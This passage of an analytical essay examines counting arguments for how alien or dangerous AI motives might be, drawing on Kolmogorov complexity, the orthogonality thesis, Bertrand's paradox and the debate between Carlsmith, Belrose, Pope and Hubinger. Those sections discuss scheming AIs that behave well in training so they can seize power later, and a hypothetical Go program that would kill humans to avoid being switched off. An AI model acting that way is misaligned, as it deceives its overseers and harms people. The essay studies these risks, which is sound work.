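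The stricter test seems better for questions about safety. People will use AI systems in situations that the developers never tried, where two systems that behaved alike in the laboratory may behave differently. But motives that look very different to us can produce similar behaviour, so even a strict test of behaviour can miss differences that matter to the size argument.

*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) gives an extreme example. For a system that follows the softmax rule, the logarithm of the probability of each action is itself a reward function that produces the same behaviour. One robot might join its owner on 90% of evenings because it likes company, and another because it gets more reward for whatever it is already likely to do. If we counted motivational systems only by behaviour in that home, the two robots would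 count as one system, although most people would understand the first motive at once and find the second very strange.

The robot's behavior also depends on the software that uses the rewards. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) points out that a system that seeks some reward behaves just like one that avoids the negative of that reward, and that the two explanations are about equally complex. In the toy language, reversing all 20 signs turns every reward into a punishment and vice versa. The robot then pursues everything it used to avoid, unless the software also changes from seeking reward to avoiding it, in which case the robot behaves exactly as before. This is another reason to keep the software fixed when counting drive descriptions.

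### What changes when the language changes

The toy language is only one way to write down drives. Computer scientists compare languages using Kolmogorov complexity, which Yampolskiy proposed as a measure for mind designs. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x in a language U is the length in bits, |y|, of the shortest description y that produces x: C_U(x) = min{|y| : U(y) = x}.

A robot whose 20 drives reward consecutive triggers with the same strength has a short description, such as "triggers 1 to 20, reward, strength 10". Most lists of drives have no such pattern. There are fewer than 2^313 strings shorter than 313 bits, so in any description language, fewer than one in 128 of the toy language's 320-bit strings can have a description that short.

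The main result about different languages is the invariance theorem. It applies to general-purpose languages, which can express anything a computer can compute. Changing from one such language to another changes the complexity of every object by at most a constant that depends on the two languages but not on the object. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin discovered the theorem independently in the 1960s, according to *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?* (Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, 2004).

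*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) uses the programming languages LISP and Python as its example. Putting a LISP interpreter written in Python in front of a LISP description turns it into a Python description. The interpreter's length, c bits, doesn't depend on the description, so an object's shortest Python description is at most c bits longer than its shortest LISP one. Similarly, a Python interpreter written in LISP limits how much longer the shortest LISP description can be.

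The theorem still allows some languages to be better for counting than others. Shen proves that in any language optimal in this sense, the number of objects with complexity at most n is 2^n, give or take a bounded factor. Changing the language can therefore alter the total somewhat, but its more important effect is on which objects have short descriptions.

How much this matters depends on the size of the constant. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff quote Kolmogorov's guess that reasonable languages would differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. He thought this made the complexity of *War and Peace* practically a definite number, since a few hundred bits are negligible in a novel of that length. But if two languages can differ by 300 bits, a system with a 320-bit description in one might need anywhere from 20 to 620 bits in the other. For a kilobyte description, 300 bits is less than 4%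 of the length.

Textbooks can ignore the constant because they deal with arbitrarily long strings. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* acknowledges that the constant may be large but calls it irrelevant for long enough strings. *LT^2C^2* (2013) deals with short sequences, and calls the choice of language "a fundamental problem" for them. The constant can also exceed hundreds of bits. *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) notes that it can be arbitrarily large in practice.

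Suppose one of the toy language's 1,024 triggers is a relative doing well. "Care for kin" is then in effect a single word, which takes ten bits. About 1% of the lists include it as a reward, so nearly 10^76 of the robots care for their kin.

Now suppose a rival factory uses a language whose only basic terms refer to the brightness of pixels in the robot's camera. To describe care for kin in this language, the factory has to define a face, then a particular person, then a relative, and finally a relative who is doing well. If that takes 5,000 bits, no 320-bit description can include care for kin, and the number of robots that care for kin drops from nearly 10^76 to zero. The pixel language still has 2^320 strings of 320 bits, but they describe robots with other drives, such as a liking for a bright patch in the upper left corner of the picture.

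The choice of description language affects the claim that most motives are alien. In the toy language, every trigger is a situation that somebody chose and named, and many might be things people care about. In the pixel language, almost every short description would specify a drive that no human has. Depending on the language, somebody could conclude that alien motives are common or that they are overwhelmingly common, even though nothing about minds had changed.

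The invariance theorem still holds if both languages are extended to allow arbitrary programs. A dictionary defining all 1,024 triggers in terms of pixels, at 5,000 bits each, would take about 5 million bits. Any toy description would work in the pixel language if it were preceded by that dictionary. The dictionary would add relatively little to a description of many billions of bits, but it is 16,000 times as long as a 320-bit list.

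A designer can also easily make a language that favours a particular result. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes how to make a new language that is the same as an old one, except that one very short program stands for a long one. A designer could use this trick to make a language that describes care for kin, or sorting gravel, in a few bits. So we learn little from a drive having a short description in some language, unless there is a reason to use that language.

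The online commenter dxu argues that most of these languages are irrelevant because a physical system can implement only some ways of encoding goals, and virtually all of those would classify the same goals as natural. This is a reasonable answer to rigged languages, since a bizarre goal won't be simple for a real brain or computer just because a mathematician can define a language in which it is. But a factory could build robots that use either the toy language or the pixel language, and these two differ enormously over care for kin. To settle the matter, dxu would need an account of "natural" that didn't already depend on one of the languages, and the comment doesn't give one.

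The number of motivational systems therefore depends on the language used to describe them and the test for whether two systems are the same. With the toy language and a test that ignores only the order of the drives, the number is about 10^78. If the test also ignores differences due to scale and shaping, the number still grows exponentially with the length of the description. It is small only if the test ignores most differences in motive, as when it compares only the robot's single choice before it switches off. The choice of language also matters for any rule that gives shorter descriptions a higher probability, because the language determines which descriptions are short.

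## Ruling out systems that no capable mind would have

Some of the 10^78 robots that the toy language can describe could not stay capable for long. For instance, a robot whose strongest drive rewards overheating its own processor would soon destroy it. If only a few sets of drives are compatible with high intelligence, we can learn little about advanced AI from the number of possible descriptions, because most of them describe machines that will never be highly intelligent.

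### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that intelligence rules out very few final goals, which are things an agent wants for their own sake. He pictured a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, and claimed that nearly every point on it represents a possible agent. He called this the orthogonality thesis because a point can move along one of two orthogonal, or perpendicular, axes without moving along the other. His examples include an AI that wants only to count the grains of sand on Boracay and one that wants to calculate digits of pi forever.

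Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The same route-planning software can take a robot to its owner or to a heap of gravel, and better software will get it to either place faster. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky asks readers to suppose that aliens will pay a million dollars for every paperclip people make. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make many paperclips, and they would still remember to eat. An AI that wanted paperclips for their own sake could reason the same way without being paid.

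Bostrom allowed for some exceptions. Complex motives take up memory, so a very simple system may have no room for them. A system may also need some processing power, and perhaps some intelligence, before its motives can guide its decisions. And a mind that can modify itself may not stay intelligent if it badly wants to be stupid. Yudkowsky added goals that intelligence cannot help achieve, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

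Exceptions like these hardly change the count. Suppose that 10 of the 1,024 triggers are like the overheating processor, and any robot that finds one of them rewarding soon ruins itself. About 9% of the lists contain such a drive, and removing them leaves about 8 × 10^77 robots. Even with 100 such triggers, more than a third of the lists would remain.

The gap between final goals and drives is bigger. Bostrom's thesis is about what a finished agent wants, whereas a drive description specifies the rewards that a learner starts with. A robot that is already clever might stay clever while caring only about gravel, but it might never have become clever if gravel had been its only reward. The thesis could therefore be true even if many drive descriptions never produced a capable mind.

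### Possible goals and likely ones

Descriptions stay in the count because the thesis implies that the minds they describe are possible, but it does not imply how likely any of those minds are. In a footnote, Bostrom wrote that a combination of goal and intelligence can be logically possible without being easy to build. He also denied that the thesis makes AI unpredictable. Designers may succeed in giving an AI the goal they intended, an AI copied from a human brain may inherit that person's motives, and many different goals give an agent reason to take the same intermediate steps. These are reasons to expect some motives more than others, but none comes from the thesis. Yudkowsky likewise writes that the thesis is not a claim about whether a researcher would want to build an AI that makes paperclips or one that is nice.

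Readers often miss this, according to *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. The essay distinguishes three claims: that nearly any pairing of intelligence and goals is possible, that AI has a substantial chance of being unfriendly, and that we can infer almost nothing about an agent's motives from its intelligence. The word "orthogonal" encourages the last reading because many people take it to mean "uncorrelated". In an informal poll for the essay, 14 of 16 people said that the thesis implies little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. In a second poll with different wording, 10 of 13 chose an answer about possibility, so it is hard to say how common the confusion is.

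The essay is right that possibility gives almost no support to the stronger claims. Bostrom's one claim about ease was that an AI with a simple goal, like counting sand, would be easier to create than one with human values. If so, simple goals may be more common among real AIs than we would expect from the number of possible goals. But that depends on how people build AI, and the orthogonality thesis would be true either way. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is suitably modest, concluding from the thesis only that making a system very capable does not guarantee any particular final goal, such as human welfare.

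### Whether intelligence brings moral insight

One objection to the thesis is that a sufficiently intelligent mind would see that turning people into paperclips is wrong and would stop wanting to do it. If every capable mind ends up with the same values this way, the number of drive descriptions hardly matters.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, points out that this requires three assumptions: that there is an objectively true morality, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover it, and that anyone who discovers it will be moved to act on it. Philosophers dispute all three. Häggström calls the combination the Moral Realism Tall Order and doubts it, though he does not give it a probability of zero.

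Bostrom begins his defence with David Hume's view that a belief cannot motivate anyone without a desire. If Hume was right, an AI could learn every moral truth and still not care. But the defence does not depend on this view. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent might have a desire strong enough to override them, or might become highly intelligent without ever acquiring them. It might also have nothing resembling human beliefs and desires.

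He also distinguishes intelligence from a fuller kind of rationality. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares normally about his future pains and pleasures, except those that fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning. Similarly, an AI might be very powerful yet lack whatever ability moral understanding requires.

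Yudkowsky considers the reply that such an AI would not truly understand morality. He supposes that it can predict with extreme accuracy what humans will say and think about right and wrong, and can build enormous structures around stars. What it can do doesn't depend on whether we call it intelligent or say that it understands. This seems right about which motives a capable mind could have, though it doesn't settle whether there are moral truths.

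The objection could also be partly true. Following a suggestion from Stuart Armstrong, Häggström treats an AI's changing goals as a path through the space of possible goals and asks where such paths can end. They can end almost anywhere if orthogonality holds and at only one point if the Tall Order holds, but the number of end points could also be somewhere in between. If there were 1,000, for example, the 10^78 robots would eventually have only 1,000 different final goals among them.

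Even if all capable minds converged on a single motivational system, it could be alien to humans. Häggström recalls Bostrom's discussion of the possibility that the true morality is to maximise pleasure. An AI that acted on it might convert all available matter into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure per kilogram, which would not include human brains.

### Two notions of intelligence

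In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) accept the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways to reach a given goal. They object to combining it with the claim that superintelligent AI would escape human control. People who make that claim usually mean general intelligence, the full range of human abilities taken much further. Humans can ask whether their goals are worth having, so a general superintelligence should be able to as well. Müller and Cannon conclude that the usual argument that AI poses a risk of human extinction is invalid because it uses "intelligence" in two senses.

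Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary Go program, far more capable than any real one. People who worry about AI expect it to realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances, but not that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary. They argue that a program that can consider robbing a bank and bribing its opponent should also be able to ask whether it ought to care about winning.

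Häggström answers that a mind can consider a thought without having to accept it. A more intelligent mind is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false. If "better" means "wins more games" to the Go program, then the claim that keeping a promise is better is also false when the number of wins is the same. If "better" has an objective meaning that should move any intelligent mind, the argument again depends on the Moral Realism Tall Order.

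Häggström also explains why reflection would usually leave a final goal unchanged. An AI that wants paperclips and is considering whether to care about ecosystems instead can only compare the two goals by the number of paperclips each would produce. Switching would normally mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps its goal. He gives an exception in which a more powerful AI offers to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if the first AI adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, and threatens to destroy it if it refuses. The first AI then switches for the sake of the paperclips. Häggström admits that his reasoning is partly circular, since it assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal.

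Müller and Cannon's best evidence is that humans do revise their goals. They say that even a person brought up to count grains of sand could reconsider that goal. But such a person would also get hungry, bored and lonely, and these drives provide reasons to stop counting. A robot with 20 drives could revise its goals in the same way. If it likes sorting gravel and also wants to please its owner, it may give up sorting at night because the noise wakes her. It has changed a goal without changing its drives, so the revision gives no reason to remove its drive description from the count.

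Reflection would reduce the number of possible motivational systems only if it led robots with very different drives to the same conclusions. Humans revise their goals, but this is weak evidence that robots would converge this way, because humans start with similar drives.

### Partial constraints between goals and intelligence

In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor takes a position between the two sides. She distinguishes the weak form of orthogonality, that an agent with any given goal and level of intelligence can exist, from a strong form that Yudkowsky also states. The strong form says that building an agent with a particular goal is no harder than the goal itself makes it. Taylor takes this to mean that the code for the whole agent is about as long as the code for its intelligence plus the code for its goal. She thinks the strong form is false and that greater intelligence tends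 to change values. But she also rejects what she calls diagonality, the view that final goals converge to a single point as intelligence increases.

One of her arguments is that highly intelligent agents will tend to get rid of inconsistent preferences, while agents of limited intelligence can't make all their preferences consistent because the calculations are too hard. Suppose a robot prefers laughter to music, music to silence, and silence to laughter. Someone could charge it a little for each swap and lead it around the circle until it had nothing left. The toy language excludes circular preferences like these by giving every drive a number, so it leaves out some of the motives that a simple mind might have.

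Another argument is that goals depend on concepts, which change as a mind learns more. A robot that values having its owner at home may have to decide whether a video call counts. Taylor expects this problem to grow with intelligence, and suggests that the concept of a paperclip is most relevant to minds of about human level. "Paperclip" might be an awkward category for a mind that thought in terms of fundamental physics. She knows of no satisfactory method for translating old values into new concepts.

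Goals can also share code with the rest of a mind. A drive to look at faces needs only a few more bits in a robot whose navigation software already recognises faces, but it needs a whole face detector in a robot without that software. So some combinations of ability and motive are simpler than others, contrary to the strong form.

Taylor gives reasons to expect a correlation between intelligence and values, but she does not claim to have measured it. She guesses that the two are "3 degrees off" from diagonal, and says it is unclear what question that number is an answer to. She also thinks the great size of mind-space mainly supports the weak form. If she is right, some of the toy descriptions would be much more natural than others for a capable mind, but not many would be ruled out completely.

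The AI researcher Wei Dai replied that alignment matters as much as ever unless all mature superintelligences end up with the same values. If their values can differ, and only some of the possible values match what human values are or should be, people still need to influence which values they end up with.

### Drives that a learner may need

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) also denies that intelligence and values are separate. It points out that perception, learning and reasoning evolved because they helped organisms survive, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. This is true of animals, but it doesn't follow that a machine must share an animal's needs. It is more useful to ask which drives a system must have to learn at all.

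In *Two subsystems: Learning & Steering*, a post last revised in January 2026, Byrnes sorts possible drives into three categories. Category A contains whatever general intelligence requires. His main candidate is curiosity, because game-playing programs have needed something like it to succeed at games such as *Montezuma's Revenge*. Curiosity may not be enough, since a curious machine could spend forever finding patterns in the shapes of clouds. Byrnes suggests that a learner may also need a drive to pay attention to useful things such as human speech, as newborn babies seem to have. Other signals may help set up the learning system itself.

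Category B contains all the other drives of a typical human, including hunger, pain, disgust, awe, and the social instincts behind love, guilt and fairness. Category C is anything else a programmer could write, such as a drive to invent a better solar cell or a drive to do whatever a supervisor wants, though Byrnes notes that nobody knows how to implement the latter.

The number of drives in Category A is uncertain. Byrnes excludes the social instincts from it partly because of high-functioning sociopaths he has known. They understood science, language and other people, and carried out elaborate plans. They could answer questions about honour and justice correctly but did not care about either. He also mentions people with autism or schizophrenia, and a woman without an amygdala who feels almost no negative social emotions. All these people are generally intelligent, though their social drives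 differ greatly.

The evidence suggests that a mind can do without many particular social instincts, but it does not show that a mind could learn as much with none. Byrnes grants that the sociopaths had some, since they were more interested in manipulating people than toys. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* similarly says that its author knows of no human without any social or moral instincts. Category A could therefore include a basic interest in other people, though Byrnes finds it very hard to believe that any social instinct is essential.

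Suppose that three of the toy language's 20 drives belong to Category A, so that every capable robot must find it rewarding to see something new, to hear speech and to look at faces, and the strength of each of these drives is fixed. The other 17 drives are free and take 16 bits each, or 272 bits in total. Dividing 2^272 by the 17! possible orders gives about 2 × 10^67 robots, so about one in 41 billion of the original robots remains. If the three drives must be present but can have any strength, about 7 × 10^71 remain.

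Requiring a drive removes far more lists than forbidding one, because a list is unlikely to contain any particular drive by chance. The number of survivors is still enormous unless nearly all the drives are necessary:

| Drives fixed by necessity | Bits left free | Robots remaining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 320 | 9 × 10^77 |
| 3 | 272 | 2 × 10^67 |
| 10 | 160 | 4 × 10^41 |
| 15 | 80 | 10^22 |
| 19 | 16 | 65,536 |

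Necessary drives also affect how alien the remaining robots are. Humans are curious and pay attention to speech and faces, so we would recognise something of ourselves in every robot on the reduced list. But Byrnes thinks an innate curiosity drive may be necessary only early in training. An AI that already knows a great deal and wants to invent a better solar cell will look for new information because it has learned that this helps. Its programmers could then switch the drive off, and the mature AI might not seek information for its own sake.

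### The thin-surface objection

The count so far has treated the remaining drives as free to vary independently. Pope (2023), in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, argues that real minds don't vary this way. Yudkowsky had described mind-space on a podcast as a giant sphere with all humans in one tiny corner. Pope replied that real data with many measurements per item almost never fills a sphere. It lies on thin, twisted surfaces or strands with vast empty gaps between them, and he expects the same of the powerful minds that people could build in the near future.

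The intrinsic dimension of such a shape is the number of independent quantities needed to specify a point within the region the data occupies. Specifying an ant's position in a room takes three numbers, but if the ant is walking along a thread, its distance along the thread from one end is enough. The thread therefore has an intrinsic dimension of one, however tangled it is. Similarly, if a factory sets all 20 of a robot's drive strengths by turning three dials, its robots vary in only three dimensions, even though each has 20 strengths.

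Pope has two main reasons to expect a low intrinsic dimension. The first is that few learning methods seem to produce powerful minds. Both the brain and current AI systems learn mostly by prediction, with a smaller amount of reinforcement learning, even though AI researchers were generally not trying to copy the brain. The second is evidence from two experiments. One joined parts of separately trained networks into working models, and the other trained an image classifier with nearly 30 million parameters by adjusting only 40 numbers. Pope adds that most AI training data comes from humans, which is an argument about where on the surface AI will be.

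The 40-number result shows that very few adjustments can be enough for one task. It doesn't show that minds differ in only 40 ways, because networks made by adjusting only 40 numbers from a given starting point can't vary in more than 40 dimensions, whatever the task. Pope acknowledges that ordinary training is much less restricted, though he still expects its results to have a tiny intrinsic dimension compared with the whole of mind-space. The network also only labelled photographs, so the experiment isn't direct evidence about motives.

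The objection defeats one version of the size argument. If capable minds occupy only a small part of the space, we can't infer from the size of the whole space how much of that part is human, though the human share could still be tiny.

In reply, a commenter under the post defended Yudkowsky's comparison of humans to cars of the same make painted in different colours. Colour has three dimensions, and the commenter argued that Yudkowsky's picture is basically right if minds vary in 40 dimensions and humans differ in only three of them. With 10 possible settings in each dimension, there would be 10^40 kinds of mind and 10^3 kinds of human, so humans would make up one part in 10^37.

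The calculation depends more on how many dimensions humans share than on the total. If humans differed in 37 of the 40 dimensions and were fixed in only three, they would make up one part in 1,000 of the possible systems. If they differed in all 40 but used only three of the 10 settings in each, they would make up about one part in 10^21. Even if they used nine of the 10 settings in each, they would make up only about 1.5%, because a mind with the missing setting in any one dimension would count as non-human.

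That last case also shows that a mind can fall outside the human range without being alien. A mind that matches humans in 39 dimensions and has an unusually strong liking for warm rooms would be easy to recognise. The share of minds with alien motives must therefore be smaller, perhaps much smaller, than the share outside the human range.

A low intrinsic dimension does not guarantee a small count either. If each of the 40 quantities were a 16-bit number instead of one of 10 settings, there would be 2^640 combinations (more than 10^192), far more than the number of robots in the toy language.

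Neither Pope nor the commenter measured the dimension of motives. To measure it, researchers would need many capable systems with different designs, rewards and training data. They could give every system the same large set of choices and count the independent quantities needed to predict what the systems choose. If this number levelled off as they added new kinds of system, it would be a reasonable estimate for minds of those kinds. If each new design added more dimensions, the sample would still be too narrow. Today's language models alone would be a poor sample because they learn from much of the same text.

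The researchers would also have to give the choices to people from many cultures and find out which dimensions humans vary in, how much of each dimension people cover, and how far beyond the human range a motive can go before people stop recognising it.

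## Giving the remaining systems probabilities

After we exclude the robots that could not stay capable, too many remain to list, and we can't tell from their number which kind to expect. Suppose that 40 of the toy language's 1,024 triggers are human-like, meaning people also find those situations rewarding or punishing. If a factory picks each drive's trigger at random, with every trigger equally likely, each drive has a 40 in 1,024 chance (about 3.9%) of being human-like. The chance that all 20 drives are human-like is (40/1,024)^20, or about 7 × 10^-29.

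A second factory uses the same language and can produce the same set of robots, but its engineers pick a human-like trigger 95% of the time. The chance that all 20 drives are human-like is then 0.95^20, or about 36%.

Requiring all 20 is strict, because one odd drive would hardly make a robot alien. A looser test asks only for a majority:

| Chance that each drive is human-like | All 20 are human-like | At least 11 of the 20 are |
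| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.9% (all triggers equally likely) | 7 × 10^-29 | 4 × 10^-11 |
| 50% | about one in a million | 41% |
| 95% | 36% | over 99.9999% |

Under the looser test, the first factory produces a mostly human-like robot only about once in 25 billion attempts. If every capable robot needs an interest in novelty, speech and faces, the chance that all 20 drives are human-like rises only to about 10^-24.

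### The principle of indifference

The principle of indifference treats all possibilities as equally likely, so the probabilities it gives depend on how the possibilities are listed. Somebody who doesn't know which factory built the next robot could use it to reach three different estimates of the chance that all 20 of the robot's drives are human-like, without learning anything more about the factory. If every list of triggers is equally likely, the chance is 7 × 10^-29. If every number of human-like drives from 0 to 20 is equally likely, it is about 5%. If the only two possibilities are that the drives are all human-like or that they aren't, it is 50%.

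The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand gave a famous example from geometry. An equilateral triangle has its three corners on a circle, and a chord, a straight line joining two points on the circle, is drawn at random. Bertrand asked how likely the chord is to be longer than a side of the triangle.

1. Pick two random points on the circle and join them. Turn the triangle so that one corner sits on the first point. The chord is longer than a side if the second point lands on the arc between the other two corners, which is a third of the circle. The chance is 1/3.
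2. Pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord that crosses the radius there at a right angle. The chord is longer than a side if the point is in the half of the radius nearer the centre. The chance is 1/2.
3. Pick a random point inside the circle and draw the chord that has this point as its midpoint. The chord is longer than a side if the point lies within a smaller circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area. The chance is 1/4.

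The first method spreads the probability evenly over endpoints, the second over distances from the centre and the third over midpoints. Nothing in the question determines which method to use. The question has a definite answer once somebody describes a physical procedure. For example, spinning a pointer twice and joining the two places where it stops gives 1/3. For the robots, we would need to know the factory's procedure.

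### Carlsmith's two counting arguments

The main dispute about counting arguments in AI safety concerns schemers, which are AIs that perform well in training so that they can gain power later and pursue their own goals. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) gave a probability of about 25%, which he said was a gut estimate, that standard training methods would turn an AI capable of scheming into a schemer. His reasoning is similar to the size argument, except that he counts the goals of trained systems rather than drive descriptions.

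Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins. A model that does well without scheming must have a fairly specific goal, such as the coins, something closely linked to them, or the reward itself. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness, because any of these gives it a reason to collect coins now and act on its real goal later. So more possible schemers than non-schemers would do well in training, and training will probably produce a schemer. Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument.

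He gives the strict argument less weight than a vaguer version, because it seems to assume that training is equally likely to produce any model that scores well. Gradient descent, the training process that repeatedly makes small changes to a network's parameters to improve its score, might favour one class of model over another. He compares this to predicting where a man named Bob will eat. The area may have ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but if Bob prefers Mexican food, he may well choose a Mexican restaurant.

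The hazy counting argument is the version that persuades Carlsmith. There seem to be lots of ways for a model to end up as a schemer and still score well, so scheming deserves substantial probability unless there is a strong reason why training would avoid it. The number of ways still matters here. Carlsmith gives little weight to the possibility that a model behaves well in training because it wants the laboratory's staff to get pay rises, since that is only one very particular goal. He admits that the hazy argument is unprincipled and suspects that he may take scheming seriously partly because the people around him do.

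### The parallel with overfitting

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) attacks both versions by using the same reasoning to reach a plainly false conclusion. A network overfits when it learns its training examples but fails on new ones. To succeed on new examples, it has to compute something fairly specific, whereas an overfitting network can do almost anything with them. There are therefore more ways to overfit than to generalise, so by this reasoning training should nearly always produce networks that overfit.

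Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of numbers to add and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 ways to assign a sum to every pair, a number with more than 430 million digits. Requiring the right answers to the 992 problems the network trained on shortens that number by only about 4,300 digits, and nearly all the remaining assignments get nearly all the other sums wrong. The network nevertheless learned to solve problems that were not in its training set.

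Larger networks can represent more functions, most of them useless, yet they usually generalise better than smaller ones. Training can also produce the bad functions: researchers have deliberately trained networks that answer the training examples almost perfectly but do no better than chance on new ones. Belrose and Pope conclude that gradient descent does not pick randomly from the functions that fit the training data.

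They blame the principle of indifference. It gives the right odds for dice only because people make dice to land on each face equally often. If every orientation of a resting die were equally likely, dice would often balance on their corners. Without the principle, they see little reason to expect schemers, and they put the probability that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

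Belrose and Pope also consider a restricted version of the principle of indifference from the philosopher Michael Huemer, who would apply indifference only to the variables that explain the others. If an AI had a separate slot for its goal, and the goal explained its behaviour, his rule might let us treat goals as equally likely without doing the same for behaviours. The parallel with overfitting would then no longer hold. They answer that trained networks are unlikely to have such a slot, because training a whole network for a task usually works better than assembling it from reusable parts. They see a goal as a way of summarising patterns in what a system does.

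This answer is less convincing for the brain-like systems that Byrnes expects, which would have a slot for a reward function. But a programmer fills that slot, so the programmer's intentions and mistakes explain the drives. Huemer's rule would then apply to those intentions and mistakes, and the rule gives no reason to think they would make all 1,024 triggers equally likely.

### Counting programs instead of functions

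The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted programs instead of functions. He gave the example of data points that lie on a straight line. Only one function is that line, while any number of others pass through the same points and leave the line between them. But many programs compute the same function, and he argued that a proper count has to include all of them.

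Suppose every program is 1,000 bits long, specifying the line takes 100 bits, and memorising the points takes 600. The leftover bits can take any values. They can determine the output away from the points in a program that memorises, and in either kind of program they can be comments that have no effect. So 2^900 programs draw the line and 2^400 memorise the points, which makes a random program 2^500 times as likely to draw the line as to memorise the points. In this case, counting programs gives the correct prediction that learning will generalise.

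The same thing happens in the toy language. The total of 10^78 robots comes from counting strings that list the same drives in different orders as one robot. But if a factory writes its 320-bit strings by tossing coins, a robot with more strings is more likely to be built. A robot with 20 different drives has 20! strings, while a robot with the same drive 20 times over has only one. The first robot is therefore about 2.4 × 10^18 times as likely as the second, although each counts as one motivational system.

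Belrose replied that counting parameter settings, a neural network's equivalent of programs, does not complete the argument for scheming. Counting functions at least makes it clear why people might think there are more schemers. Whether more parameter settings produce schemers than non-schemers is an empirical question, and Belrose had seen no argument that settled it. Hubinger agreed that it is hard to connect such low-level facts about a network to something like deception.

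They also disagreed about whether anyone had meant to count functions. Hubinger said he never had. But in an earlier talk he had described one class of well-behaved model as having essentially one member, which makes little sense if each parameter setting counts separately. His reply weakens the parallel with overfitting, because a count of programs can predict generalisation. But Belrose is right that somebody would still have to show that such a count favours schemers.

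### Carlsmith's reply

In his own reply, Carlsmith returned to Bob and the restaurants. Suppose a town has 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one, and we know only that Bob ate at one of them. It seems reasonable to give a Chinese restaurant a high probability. Now suppose the town also has 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room, and that last week Bob played golf. Counting would have led us to expect a cinema, but Carlsmith doubts that we can learn much from this mistake about where Bob eats. Similarly, we may learn little about scheming from seeing that networks don't overfit, unless the same bias in training discourages both overfitting and scheming.

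He also asked what Belrose and Pope would use instead of indifference. If one of the 1,000 people in a town is a murderer and we know nothing else, we would naturally give each person a small and roughly equal probability, even though the town, unlike a die, wasn't designed to make the possibilities equally likely. But he was more interested in evidence about gradient descent than in the philosophy. If gradient descent turned out to disfavour schemers, he would be happy to give counting less weight.

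The restaurant example also shows that a hazy counting argument depends little on the exact count. If every restaurant is equally likely, the chance that Bob ate Chinese food is 91%. If every cuisine is equally likely, it is 33%. Someone who gives the two methods equal weight would get 62%.

For the robots, the chance that a list is all human-like is 7 × 10^-29 if every list is equally likely, and 50% if "all human-like" and "not all human-like" are equally likely. Giving the two methods equal weight makes the chance about 25%, and it would barely change if the language had a trillion times as many alien triggers. If the process might favour a whole class of systems, the answer depends almost entirely on how likely we think that is.

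### Whether any reasonable weighting gives the same answer

A LessWrong post published in May 2026 applied Bertrand's paradox to counting arguments about AI. It compared counting goals to judging areas from a Mercator map, where Greenland looks almost as large as Africa. Counting goals represents complicated minds in a much simpler space, which can make some kinds of mind look far more common than they are. The author recommended studying the process that selects AI systems and was sceptical of anyone, optimist or pessimist, who claimed to predict their motives with confidence.

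One commenter replied that the same problem arises in choosing the probabilities, because almost all ways of spreading probability over minds make friendly minds rare unless somebody adds a lot of very specific information. The author called this a counting argument about counting arguments. Another commenter, under Belrose and Pope's essay, had similarly argued that most goals are misaligned on every measure that seems reasonable. Someone else asked why the same reasoning wouldn't rule out image classifiers and speech synthesisers, which also work only because training produces what people want.

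The 2026 post gives legs as a counterexample. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, perhaps only a minute fraction would produce one with legs, while most would produce blobs of brain tissue. Yet a selection process that reliably produces legs is not hard to create. Nobody knows how hard it would be to create one that reliably produces AI systems that don't want to kill people.

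In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares the size argument to creationist calculations of how unlikely it is for a protein to form by chance. Those calculations ignore that evolution modifies proteins that already work. For example, the proteins for seeing red and green are about 96% alike, so one can evolve from the other far more easily than from nothing. Developers likewise build AI from human data and earlier systems. Gyges argues that some pessimists reason as if AIs were drawn at random, and quotes a warning about a superintelligence with "a randomly generated utility function", meaning randomly chosen preferences.

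A contributor to another LessWrong discussion argued that the pessimists' case can work even if training is completely deterministic, because if nobody knows which training methods lead to which goals, the result is like a random draw from our point of view. This is a legitimate use of probability, but the probabilities should then reflect everything people know about how developers train AI, which is more than the number of possible goals.

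The commenter on the 2026 post was right that any weighting favouring friendly minds must contain specific information. The second robot factory's 95% preference for human-like triggers also contains such information, simply because the engineers want to sell robots to people. We can't learn from the count whether AI developers can supply enough information of this kind, or whether it will shape an AI's motives as they intend.

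The same commenter made up numbers to illustrate the pessimistic view. A random but highly capable network would have almost no chance of being friendly. Starting from a pretrained model would raise the chance to about 20%, and post-training would raise it to perhaps 50%. The commenter concluded that counting arguments are somewhat informative, but that almost all the work is in finding out how training changes the probabilities.

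### Weighting systems by simplicity

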